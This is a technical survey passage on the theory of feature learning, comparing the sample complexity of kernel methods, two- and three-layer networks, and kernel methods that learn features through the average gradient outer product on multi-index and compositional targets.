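The 998 irrelevant coordinates have dropped out. Each neuron started with its own random w_1 and w_2, so the new weight vectors point in many directions within the relevant plane.

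For a general target f, the leading term is Hw/√(2π), where H is the Hessian of f (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over inputs. Since f does not change along irrelevant directions, H maps every vector into the relevant subspace. Damian and colleagues assume that H has rank r, which ensures that the new weights span the whole subspace.

A random vector w of length one has a component of only about 1/√d in a given relevant direction, so the useful part of the gradient has a length of about 1/√d. Averaging n random vectors, each of length about √d, leaves a sampling error of length about √(d/n). The sample size n must therefore exceed about d² for the error to be smaller than the useful part.

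After this step, the algorithm freezes the hidden weights, redraws the offsets at random and fits the output weights by gradient descent with weight decay, which amounts to ridge regression. This second stage is a random feature model, so it has the same weakness as other kernel methods. But its features now depend on r variables instead of d, so it needs about r^p samples instead of d^p. The theorem's total is d²r + dr^p samples, and drawing fresh data for the second stage lowers it to d²r + r^p.

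Damian and colleagues tested this in ten dimensions on a target that depends only on x_1, with a quadratic and a quartic polynomial each contributing half the variance. The label noise was as large as the signal. The network's excess risk dropped abruptly from 1, the level of always predicting zero, to almost 0. Random features and the neural tangent kernel settled at 0.5, having fitted the quadratic half but not the quartic. The network can learn the direction from the quadratic half, after which fitting the quartic half is no harder than it would be in one dimension. Ten dimensions is a small test, but the plateau at 0.5 matches the kernel theory's prediction.

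The hidden layer can also be reused for a second target that is another polynomial in the same directions. Retraining only the output weights then takes about r^p samples, regardless of d. In the experiment, Damian and colleagues first trained the network on at least d² samples of a mixed quadratic and cubic target. It then learned the pure cubic x_1³ − 3x_1 from a few new samples. Learning that cubic from scratch is much harder, because its second derivative 6x_1 averages to zero, which makes the leading term of the gradient vanish. For targets like this, they give a heuristic lower bound of about d^(p/2) samples, and later theorists measure the difficulty by the information exponent.

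Stopping after one step makes the proof easier. In *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, Bietti, Bruna and colleagues instead train both layers together until convergence, in the idealised limit of infinitely small steps. Their network recovers a single hidden direction and fits the link function at nearly the best rate for a function of one variable. The architecture helps, however, because all the neurons share one weight vector and the offsets are not trained.

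### Repeating the step

Exhaustive search can locate the relevant directions with order d samples rather than d². Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka reached order d in 2020 with a purpose-built algorithm that starts from a specially computed guess. Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Wu showed in 2024 that a network can do about as well for a single direction if it reuses the same batch of data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended this to several directions in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026). Their two-layer network reaches a vanishing test error with about d samples and d² operations, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. Both figures are the best possible up to such factors, since just reading d inputs of d numbers each takes d² operations.

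They take more than one step on the hidden weights. These weights start out tiny, so the network's output stays close to zero during the whole first stage, and the activation function has zero slope at zero, so σ′(t) ≈ t there. Under these conditions the gradient for each hidden weight vector w simplifies to a multiple of Σ̂w, where

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

This is the covariance matrix of the inputs with a weight ℓ_i on each example. ℓ_i is the slope of the loss on example i when the prediction is zero, and for the squared loss it is the label, up to a constant factor. Weight decay again cancels the old weights, so every gradient step replaces w by a multiple of Σ̂w. This repeated multiplication is power iteration, a numerical method for finding a matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

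With unlimited data, Σ̂ becomes a signal matrix of rank at most r, whose range lies in the relevant subspace. For the target x_1² + ½x_2², with centred labels and the squared loss, this matrix is diagonal, with entries 2, 1, 0, …, 0 up to scaling, so the ratio κ of its largest to its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 2.

With n samples, noise also gives the irrelevant directions eigenvalues, of size about √(d/n). Each step multiplies the irrelevant part of w by this number, while it multiplies the weakest relevant part by 1/κ. (The scaling sets the largest eigenvalue to 1.) The relevant part begins at about 1/√d, so after T steps it exceeds the noise if κ^(-T)/√d > (d/n)^(T/2), or

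n > κ² d^(1+1/T).

For T = 1, this is the d² samples of Damian and colleagues, and Yatin Dandi and co-authors have shown that a single step needs at least that many. With more steps, the exponent falls towards 1.

Too many steps cause a different failure. Each step also doubles the advantage of x_1 over x_2 in the example, so after ten steps the x_2 part of every weight vector has shrunk about a thousandfold relative to the x_1 part. All neurons then point almost exactly along x_1, and the output layer has no usable information about x_2. With finite data the x_2 part is lost sooner, because the estimated x_1 direction tilts towards x_2 and adds a spurious contribution of about 1/√n to the x_2 part. The true contribution, κ^(-T)/√d, is larger than this only if n > dκ^(2T). The proof requires n to be larger by a further factor of T² log d.

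The table gives both requirements for d = 1,000 and κ = 2, ignoring constants. The theorem asks for their sum.

| Steps T | Samples to suppress the noise | Samples to keep the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 | 440,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 4 | 22,000 | 28,000,000 |

Two steps are best here, which require about 570,000 samples. As d grows, the best number of steps rises like √(log d), and the required sample size divided by d grows more slowly than any positive power of d.

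### The loss function and the other assumptions

The proof assumes that the signal matrix has full rank r, and whether it does depends on both the loss and the target. Suppose the target is h(x_1) + h(x_2), where h(z) is proportional to z⁴ − 6z² + 3. This polynomial is uncorrelated with every quadratic, so for the squared loss the signal matrix is zero and power iteration has nothing to amplify. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its slope is bounded and ℓ_i becomes a capped version of the label, which does correlate with quadratics.

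Zhang and colleagues trained networks of four neurons on this target in 200, 300 and 500 dimensions. With the squared loss, no neuron lined up with x_1 or x_2 even at 80 samples per dimension. With the Huber loss, the best neuron's alignment rose from near 0 to near 1 at around 20 samples per dimension in all three cases. They argue that the full-rank assumption is mild because in practice one can choose the loss to suit the target, but they concede that it is easy to construct targets that violate the assumption for a fixed loss. Their theorem also does not cover targets with a staircase structure, where some directions become detectable only after the network has found others.

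The remaining conditions are:

- standard Gaussian inputs and noiseless polynomial labels
- a number of directions r and a degree p that stay constant as d grows
- very small initial weights and a smooth activation function with zero slope at zero
- training layer by layer, with fresh data and newly drawn offsets for the output layer.

They expect the Gaussian assumption to be unnecessary when each relevant direction mixes many inputs, because a sum of many small terms is nearly Gaussian. The assumption that r is constant matters more in applications, where a target may depend on many directions of unequal importance. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) studies targets whose directions contribute steadily decreasing amounts, and proves that a two-step training procedure achieves the best possible scaling of the excess risk.

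Layer-by-layer training departs furthest from practice and is partly responsible for the problem of stopping in time. In the analysis, the output stays near zero, so the labels keep pushing every neuron towards the strongest direction until the stage ends. If both layers trained together, the network would fit the strong direction, and the remaining errors would point towards the weaker ones. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind for two-layer networks with small initial weights. Gradient descent moves from one saddle point (a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction) to the next and learns the top directions of a label-weighted covariance matrix.

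Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained both layers of a small network with Adam, a standard optimiser, on the target x_1² + ½x_2². The number of samples needed was d^α, where the exponent α fell towards 1 as the dimension d increased. The test was easy because the activation function was t² and four such neurons can represent the target exactly. According to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), existing analyses do not fully describe standard gradient training even when the target is just two ReLU neurons.

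### A thousand dimensions and degree four

If d = 1,000 and p = 4, and we count only powers of d, a kernel needs 10^12 samples, a network that takes one step on its hidden weights needs 10^6, and one that takes several steps needs 10^3. The gap in computation is even larger. A table of similarities between 10^12 inputs has 10^24 entries, while the network needs about 10^6 operations, ignoring slowly growing factors.

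Those factors and the constants narrow the gap. Counting coefficients exactly lowers the kernel's figure to about 4 × 10^10, and the network's figure rises from 10^3 to the 570,000 in the table when κ is 2. The 570,000 covers only the search for the directions. The theorem's bound on the final test error, even in its sharpest version, also has a factor of κ^(2pT)(log d)^(2p+1). With two steps this factor is about 2 × 10^12, so at this size the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of samples. The proof applies in the limit of very large d.

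Evidence at practical sizes has to come from experiments. The Huber-loss target above has degree four. If its threshold of 20 samples per dimension also holds at d = 1,000, a network needs about 20,000 samples to find a relevant direction. Fitting the polynomial afterwards takes additional samples, but their number does not grow with d. Finding the direction takes many more than 10^3 samples, but two million times fewer than the 4 × 10^10 the kernel needs.

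### Gradient descent on all the data at once

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a setting closer to ordinary training. They run plain gradient descent on the hidden weights, using the full dataset at every step, and keep the output weights fixed. They let n and d grow together at a constant ratio δ = n/d and look for the exact ratio at which the network starts to find the relevant directions, which Zhang and colleagues leave undetermined.

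Montanari and Wang split the relevant subspace into easy and hard directions. Suppose the label is a function of two coordinates, z_1 and z_2, and does not change when they are swapped. The direction z_1 + z_2 is easy because the label generally carries information about whether this sum is large or small. The direction z_1 − z_2 is hard because swapping the coordinates flips its sign but leaves the label and the sum unchanged, so the average of z_1 − z_2 given the label and the sum is always zero.

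Dandi and co-authors showed earlier that gradient descent picks up easy directions within a fixed number of steps, for any positive δ. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps the hidden weights remain essentially perpendicular to the hard ones. This is because a random weight vector overlaps with a given direction by only about 1/√d, and a fixed number of steps can multiply this by no more than a constant. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues need a number of steps that grows with d.

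What happens next depends on the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix that describes its curvature around the current weights. For a single neuron it has the form

(1/n) Σ_i g_i x_i x_iᵀ,

another label-weighted covariance matrix, except that the weight g_i depends on the current prediction for example i as well as on its label. Once the network has learned the easy directions, the gradient becomes small and training slows down near a saddle point. If δ is above a threshold δ_NN, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvector leans towards the hard directions. The loss falls along that eigenvector, so a small overlap grows by a constant factor with every step and becomes substantial after a number of steps proportional to log d. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors carries information about the hard directions.

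Montanari and Wang compute the threshold for phase retrieval, the task of finding u from labels (u · x)². The best known fast algorithm starts to work at δ = 0.5. For one neuron with GeLU activation, a smooth variant of the ReLU, trained with the Huber loss, they predict a threshold of about 6.0. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting closely match this prediction. In 1,000 dimensions, the neuron needs about 6,000 samples, the best known fast algorithm 500, and a rotation-invariant kernel about 500,000. The neuron needs more samples than that algorithm because its loss and activation function determine the weights g_i, which differ from the ideal ones. Starting from the algorithm's output instead of a random point cut the neuron's requirement about fivefold.

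The same mechanism gives an explanation of grokking, the delayed improvement on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted the training data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 87,500 samples, the training loss fell first while the test loss did not change. The neuron turned towards u only later, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay lengthens as δ approaches the threshold from above, because the negative eigenvalue separates less clearly from the rest.

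Montanari and Wang prove the threshold for the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. They do not prove that gradient descent follows the negative eigenvector over the longer period of log d steps, though their simulations support this hypothesis. Their result also concerns only weak recovery, which means that the weights have some overlap with the hard directions that does not shrink as d grows. It does not show that the network covers all the relevant directions or reaches a small excess risk. Zhang and colleagues prove both, but they need a slightly larger sample size and a training procedure designed for the proof.

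## The view that depth widens the gap

A two-layer network can find a few relevant directions, but some simple targets depend on all of them. Take 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs and let

p(x) = (x_1² + … + x_50² − x_51² − … − x_100²)/√200,

f(x) = p(x)³.

The relevant dimension r equals d, so the theorems about multi-index models give no useful guarantee here. But f is only a cubic function of one number, which is itself a quadratic function of the inputs. Many theorists think this is the structure that matters in practice. In their view, targets are compositional, meaning built from simpler functions, and each extra layer lets a network learn one more stage of the construction, whereas a kernel method cannot learn in stages.

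### Compositional functions

Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and co-authors developed the original argument in the 2010s, which was about what networks can represent. Suppose a function combines eight inputs in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It is a tree of seven functions of two variables each. If all seven have bounded slope, a grid of about 100 cells describes each one to within roughly 0.1, so 700 cells describe the whole. A general function of eight variables with bounded slope needs about 10^8 cells. A deep network can use the tree structure to avoid this growth, but a shallow one cannot. Poggio and co-authors also argue that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has such a sparse compositional structure. However, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that representing such a function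 is not the same as learning it.

A cipher is easy to compute, so it is compositional in Poggio's sense. But Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, points out that learning such a function from input-label pairs alone is probably intractable. Any theorem about learning compositional functions therefore has to restrict the compositions it covers and show that training finds the intermediate stages.

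### Recovering the inner feature

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proved such a theorem for targets g(p(x)), where p(x) = xᵀAx is an unknown quadratic feature and g is an unknown function of one variable. If g is a polynomial of degree q, the target has degree 2q in the inputs, so a kernel method needs about d^(2q) samples.

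Their network has a frozen inner layer of random neurons, a middle layer whose weights start at zero, and an output layer. Training takes one large gradient step on the middle weights and then fits the output weights. After the first step, every middle neuron receives the same signal, up to its sign and offset:

φ(x) = c · (1/n) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x),

where c is a constant and K is the kernel that the random inner neurons define. In high dimension, averaging against K shrinks the degree-k part of the target by a factor of about d^k. The target has mean zero and no linear part, so its quadratic part dominates φ.

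That quadratic part is almost exactly a multiple of p. In the example, p is a sum of 100 independent terms and behaves like a standard normal variable z. The cube z³ equals 3z + (z³ − 3z), and for large d the second term is nearly uncorrelated with every quadratic function of the inputs. The quadratic part of p³ is therefore close to 3p. For a general g, the factor 3 becomes the average of g′(z). The middle layer thus holds a scaled copy of p, and the output layer only has to fit a function of one variable.

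The useful part of φ has size about d^(-2), and averaging over n examples leaves an error of about 1/√n, so this method needs about d^4 samples. For the cubic example at d = 100, that is 10^8 samples, compared with 10^12 for a kernel method.

In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) lowered the number of samples needed by taking many gradient steps instead of one, and allowed features p of any fixed degree k. In their network the inner layers produce a single number u(x), and the output is u(x) plus a small network applied to u(x). The first stage of training fits u to the labels, which yields the best-fitting polynomial of degree k, a multiple of p. This takes about d^k samples because a polynomial of degree k has about d^k coefficients. The second stage fits the remaining function of one variable, using a number of samples that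 hardly depends on d. A kernel method needs about d^(kq) samples for the same target.

For quadratic features, the network needs on the order of d² samples, which is the best possible scaling because A has about d²/2 unknown entries. Each stage is a kernel regression with a convex loss, but the combination is not a kernel method, because the second regression uses a variable that the first one learned from the labels.

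The exponent hides a margin. The theorem guarantees an error of about d^(-α) from d^(k+3α) samples, so an error of 0.1 for the cubic example takes 10^7 samples instead of 10^4, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is still far below 10^12. The assumptions are more restrictive:

- The average of g′(z) must not be zero. For g(p) = p² − 1 it is zero, the quadratic part of the target vanishes as d grows, and the first stage finds nothing.
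- The feature p must be a sum of about d independent terms of similar size, which makes it nearly Gaussian.
- The inner activation function must be a polynomial of degree k, so the architecture already contains the degree of the hidden feature.

Wang and colleagues also trained all the layers together with Adam, on a target that was the cube of a cubic feature p, in 16 to 40 dimensions. The test error fell to nearly zero at around d³ samples, and the network's inner number u(x) became almost perfectly correlated with p. At d = 40, d³ is 64,000, while the kernel scaling of d⁹ gives about 3 × 10^14. The experiment supports the account of how learning proceeds, although the inner activation was again a cubic matched to the feature.

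*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-step method to several quadratic features at once, again with about d^4 samples. As with linear directions, the network can reuse these features to learn a new target from a number of samples that does not depend on d. The paper's error bound contains a term of order d^(-1/6), as does the bound of Nichani and colleagues for general g. More data cannot reduce this term, which falls to 0.1 only at about a million dimensions.

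These comparisons are with kernel methods, and a two-layer network that learns features might still do as well as a three-layer one. Nichani and colleagues rule this out for one target, the positive part of xᵀAx for a suitable A. To match the three-layer network's guaranteed error, a two-layer network needs a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any fixed power of d, so gradient descent on a two-layer network of moderate width would need a superpolynomial number of steps. The lower bound is roughly d raised to a multiple of d^(1/12). That exponent grows slowly, and d^(1/12) is only 1.8 at d = 1,000. For polynomial g, they only conjecture that two-layer networks need a power of d that grows with q.

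### Reducing the dimension layer by layer

The inner layer stays frozen in all these proofs, but Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all three layers of a network and analyse how it learns targets with two hidden stages. The first stage projects the input onto d^ε directions, with ε between 0 and 1, so the number of relevant directions grows with d. The second stage applies a polynomial of degree k to each projection and takes a weighted sum of the results, h. The label is g(h).

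Their main example has ε = 1/2, k = 3 and g = tanh. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 hidden directions. Finding them requires estimating 100 × 10,000 numbers, which takes about d^1.5, or 10^6, samples. After that, a two-layer network in effect runs a random feature model on 100 variables instead of 10,000. A three-layer network can use its second layer to build h, a cubic in 100 variables, which takes another 100³ = 10^6 samples. Its last layer then only has to fit a function of one variable. Dandi and colleagues describe this as a reduction of the effective dimension, here from 10,000 to 100 to 1. The table shows the part of the target that each method can fit, according to their heuristic count of powers of d.

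| Samples at d = 10,000 | Kernel method | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 (d^1.5) | nothing | terms up to degree 3 | everything |
| 10^8 (d²) | terms of degree 2 | terms up to degree 3 | everything |
| 10^12 (d³) | terms up to degree 3 | terms up to degree 6 | everything |

Dandi and colleagues prove the results in the three-layer column for a class of such targets and a special training procedure. The procedure trains the first layer on fresh batches while keeping each weight vector at length one, resets the second layer, gives it one gradient step rescaled by the covariance of the features, and fits the last layer by ridge regression. Without the rescaling, the second layer would need d^(2kε) samples instead of d^(kε). The theorem also requires equal weights in the sum that forms h, and a function g that is uncorrelated with the Hermite polynomials of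 degree 2 to k, the standard uncorrelated polynomials for Gaussian inputs. The tanh example violates the last condition, since tanh(z) correlates with the degree-3 polynomial z³ − 3z. They regard the condition as a technicality that a longer proof could remove.

Their simulations of the tanh target, in fairly low dimension and with more ordinary training, agree with the count. Kernel ridge regression needed about d²/2 samples to beat a trivial predictor and never did better than the quadratic approximation. The two-layer and three-layer networks both began to learn at around d^1.5 samples, and the three-layer network then reached a lower error than the theoretical best for two layers. Training all three layers jointly worked about as well as training them in order.

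Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, consider a harder case, with d^ε quadratic features that each depend on all the inputs. They compute eigenvectors layer by layer instead of using gradient descent. Counting parameters suggests that d^(2+ε) samples are enough, against d^4 for a kernel method when the label is a quadratic function of the features. At d = 100 and ε = 1/2, these figures are 10^5 and 10^8. In simulations with 80 to 140 dimensions, the error dropped near the predicted d^2.5 samples. The proof relies on an unproven conjecture that the leading eigenvectors computed from the data recover the features.

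### More than three layers

In each of these constructions, the first stage can be learned because it has a simple correlation with the label. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* generalizes this to a principle called low-degree compositionality. Depth makes learning efficient when every stage of the target has a low-degree correlation with the label, measured in the representation that the earlier layers have built. A product of signs such as y = sign(h_1 h_2 h_3) has no such correlation with any single h, and Dandi and colleagues give it as a case that their theory does not cover.

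For targets with more stages, Dandi and colleagues expect the same sequence of reductions, but they prove only the last one. They assume that the lower layers have already recovered their features perfectly, and show that one more gradient step then finds the next feature.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove the whole chain for a different kind of data. A random hierarchy model, introduced by Francesco Cagnetta and co-authors in 2024, generates an input from its label. It rewrites the label as one of m possible strings of s symbols, then rewrites each of those symbols in the same way, for L levels in total. The final string has s^L symbols, and the task is to recover the label from it.

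Synonyms, the strings that can come from the same parent symbol, carry identical information about the label, so the best prediction of the label from one short string is the same for all its synonyms. A layer that learns this prediction merges the synonyms, and its output can replace the hidden parent symbol. The problem left for the next layer is the same, with one fewer level.

Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, needs about m^L samples. Cagnetta and co-authors conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, the input has 32 symbols, and the two networks need about 1,000 and 2 × 10^19 samples, respectively. The convolutional network's depth and filter width s match the tree, so its architecture encodes the tree's shape, but not the rewriting rules.

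Daniely removes the limit on depth but gives the network more information, because each example carries many yes-or-no labels. The simplest labels are thresholds of low-degree polynomials in the input, and every other label is a threshold of a low-degree polynomial in simpler labels. The algorithm has no information about which labels are simple. It trains a residual network one block at a time, with each block adding a correction to the output of the previous one. The first block learns the simplest labels. Later blocks refine those predictions until they are reliable enough to serve as inputs for learning the next level of labels, and the process repeats up the hierarchy.

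The number of samples, the size of the network and the running time are all polynomial. The class includes targets that only a network of polynomial depth can express, whereas earlier guarantees covered functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. But the polynomial is large. For 100 labels that each depend on two simpler ones, the error bound is informative only beyond 10^23 examples.

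The theorem depends on the assumption that every training example comes with all its labels, including the intermediate ones. These labels reveal the intermediate steps of the computation, which is how the theorem avoids the obstacle of encryption. Daniely defends the assumption by arguing that people label the world at many levels, from "curved line" to "leaf", and that the internet contains an enormous number of such labels. But he concedes that a training example usually comes with only one of the labels that apply to it.

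### A gap in depth at fixed dimension

Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, separate the effect of depth from that of dimension by using a one-dimensional input, an angle on a circle. Their target starts from the tent function

τ(z) = 2 max(0, z) − 4 max(0, z − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying τ twice gives two teeth, and applying it L times gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) teeth. Each application takes one layer of two neurons, so 24 neurons in 12 layers produce 2,048 teeth.

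For the neural tangent kernel, the squared norm of a wave on the circle grows like the square of its frequency, whatever the depth of the network. Ganguli and Constantinescu computed the spectrum for depths 2, 3, 5 and 10, and each time the exponent was within one per cent of its predicted value. Adding layers to a lazy network therefore does not help it learn rapidly oscillating functions. The frequency of the sawtooth doubles with each layer, so its squared norm grows like 4^L, and Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that NTK regression needs on the order of 4^L samples.

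They compare this with the minimax lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn networks of depth L with bounded weights. For the class containing the sawtooth, this bound is between about L³ and L⁴. At L = 4, the kernel's figure and L⁴ are both 256. At L = 12, the kernel's figure is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000, a ratio of about 810.

The figure of 4^L is probably too high for the sawtooth. The proof uses a bound for the hardest function whose norm is no larger than the sawtooth's, and the sawtooth need not be that function. A smoothing method should need only a few samples per tooth, which suggests about 2^L samples in total. This is still exponential, but it overtakes L⁴ only beyond L = 16.

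The floor describes the best estimator, not a trained network. The upper bound assumes a procedure that finds the best-fitting network in the class, and Ganguli and Constantinescu call their guarantees "statistical, not algorithmic". In their own experiments, from about L = 5 onwards, no training run recovered the sawtooth. They varied the depth, width, activation function and optimiser, and added residual connections and normalisation, but the test error always stayed near 1/12, the error of always predicting the mean. Based on the number of samples per tooth, kernel regression should fit the sawtooth at L = 5 from a few hundred samples. The kernel would probably beat the trained network on this target at every depth they could test.

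To show a gap that training does achieve, they switched to a parity, the product of 4 out of 30 inputs that are each 1 or −1. With 10,000 samples, a trained network reached a test error of about 3 × 10^(-7), while NTK regression stayed at about 1, no better than always predicting zero. The network had only two layers, so the experiment shows the value of feature learning but doesn't test the effect of depth. On smooth targets (low-frequency cosines), the kernel did as well as or better than a wide two-layer network. With 5,000 samples, the kernel's error was about 10^(-11) and the network's was about 10^(-7).

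## The view that kernel methods can learn features too

The lower bounds for kernel methods in the previous sections all assume a similarity function that does not depend on the labels. Mikhail Belkin, Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy, Lorenzo Rosasco and their co-authors accept these bounds but argue that a kernel method can avoid them, as a neural network can, by using the training data to reshape the kernel and find the relevant directions. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the argument from compositional functions, has worked with Rosasco on one such method. The simplest of these methods needs only kernel regression and some linear algebra, with no neural network or backpropagation.

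### The average gradient outer product

A multi-index target f(x) = g(Lx) changes only along the r rows of L, so its gradient at any input is a combination of those rows. A single gradient shows a single direction. To collect them all, one multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages over the inputs:

G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

This d-by-d matrix G is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its entry (j, k) is the average of the slope in coordinate j times the slope in coordinate k. For f = x_1x_2 with independent standard inputs, the gradient is (x_2, x_1, 0, …, 0), so on average G has ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else. In general, the eigenvectors of G with non-zero eigenvalues span the relevant subspace.

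The target is unknown, and estimating its gradient in high dimension is normally no easier than estimating the target itself. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the gradient of a fitted kernel predictor instead, even if that predictor is still poor. Their kernel has an adjustable distance,

K_G(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀ G (x − z))),

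which amounts to applying an ordinary kernel to the rescaled inputs G^(1/2)x. The Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, then runs as follows:

1. Set G to the identity matrix.
2. Compute the table K of similarities between the training inputs under the current G, and solve α = K^(-1)y.
3. Compute the gradient of f̂(x) = Σ_i α_i K_G(x, x_i) at every training input, and replace G by the average outer product of these gradients.
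4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds.

Suppose the target is x_1x_2 and each input has 1,000 coordinates. In the first round, x_1 and x_2 account for about 0.2% of the squared distance between two random inputs, so the kernel hardly responds to them. If G is then close to its ideal value, they account for nearly all of the squared distance, and the next fit is almost a two-dimensional problem. Step 3 differentiates the kernel with respect to the input using an explicit formula. Any differentiable predictor could replace the kernel.

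Radhakrishnan and colleagues derived the loop from the hypothesis that, in a trained network, the matrix WᵀW of each layer's weights is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Their proofs cover much narrower cases, such as a single training example or a first layer below infinitely wide random layers. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different relation, derived from first principles. The RFM can work even if the hypothesis is not exact.

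It also reproduces some behaviour that people associate with neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained it on 553 images of planes and trucks with a small star in one corner, whose colour indicated the label. Training accuracy was 100% in every round, but test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as G concentrated on the star. This resembles grokking, but it happens without gradient descent.

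### Older statistics

Statisticians had developed most of the ideas behind feature learning with kernels by 2001. In 1989, Wolfgang Härdle and Thomas Stoker proposed estimating the direction of a single-index model by averaging the gradient of the regression function. This fails for a target like (u·x)² with symmetric inputs, because gradients on opposite sides cancel. Averaging the outer product of the gradient with itself avoids the cancellation.

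Ker-Chau Li's sliced inverse regression (1991) estimates the relevant subspace without fitting a predictor. It sorts the examples by label, cuts them into slices and averages the inputs in each slice. For Gaussian inputs, irrelevant coordinates average to zero in every slice, so the averages lie in the relevant subspace. In 1992 Li proposed using the eigenvectors of the target's average Hessian instead. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) analysed a single large gradient step, which multiplies each weight vector by an estimate of this average Hessian.

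The closest predecessor of the RFM, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge, is a 2001 method by Marian Hristache and co-authors. It alternates between estimating the target and its gradient, and narrowing the subspace on which the target depends, but it uses local averages where the RFM uses kernel regression.

### Finding the subspace before predicting well

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why a poor predictor can have useful gradients, for inputs whose coordinates are independently 1 or −1. With n = d^(p+δ) samples, where p is a whole number and δ lies between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target of degree at most p and almost nothing else. The AGOP of the fitted predictor is then close to the AGOP of that low-degree part. If the low-degree part varies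 in all r relevant directions, the top r eigenvectors of the predictor's AGOP recover the whole subspace.

Take z = u·x for an unknown direction u, and the target

f = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

Each of the two terms contributes about half the variance. With d = 1,000 input dimensions and d^1.5, or about 32,000, samples, the kernel learns only the first term, so its excess risk is still about half that of a constant prediction. But the gradient of the first term is u everywhere, so learning that term is enough to identify u. The same kernel needs about d⁴, or 10^12, samples to predict accurately.

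The theorem requires the relevant directions not to concentrate on too few coordinates. On these inputs x_1² is always 1, so if u were the first coordinate axis, the quartic term would be constant.

The convergence is slow. The error in the estimated AGOP is of order d^(-1/4) at best, or about 0.18 for d = 1,000. The bound on the angle between the true and the estimated subspace multiplies this error by four and divides it by the strength of the weakest direction, so it guarantees little at this dimension. In simulations in 100 dimensions, however, the estimated subspace approached the true one while the test loss was still large, and five rounds of the RFM greatly reduced both the subspace error and the test loss.

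Zhu and colleagues prove less about the second fit. They show that one update of the kernel stretches the relevant directions relative to the others by a factor of at least √(1 + c/η), where c measures the weakest relevant direction and η is a small constant added to the diagonal of G. They conjecture that the second fit behaves as if the dimension were d√η. Their proposition sets η to about d^(-1/4) or more, so an ambient dimension of 1,000 would fall to about 420 at best. By their formula, the second fit would learn a higher degree than the first only if p is at least 7. The gains in the simulations must therefore come from further rounds or from conditions more favourable than those in the proposition. An alternative is to project the inputs onto the top r eigenvectors and fit a function of r variables. Zhu and colleagues expect that a large d would not make this fit any harder, but they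 give no theorem for it.

### Reweighting coordinates

Repeated rounds do have a guarantee when the target depends on a few of the original coordinates. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a method that keeps only the diagonal of G, so each coordinate gets one weight, the average squared slope of the predictor along it. The method adds a small constant to every weight, because a weight of zero would stay at zero, and draws fresh data in each round.

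Their main example is

f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.

The first fit captures only the linear part of the target and raises the weights of x_1 and x_2. The kernel then needs almost no extra samples to learn functions of these two coordinates, so learning x_1x_2x_3 takes about as many samples as learning x_3 alone. Once x_3 has a large weight, x_4 can be learned in the same way. The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new coordinates that any term introduces when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for this target and 2 for x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4. For a target with leap complexity k, order d^a samples and a fixed number of rounds are enough for any a > k − 1/2.

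The saving of half a power of d is possible because the kernel's fit contains a weak signal from terms one degree higher than it can learn with that many samples. For f = x_1x_2 with d = 1,000 and d^1.75 (about 180,000) samples, the kernel's prediction is still almost useless, but the weights of x_1 and x_2 are about 0.03, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for the other coordinates.

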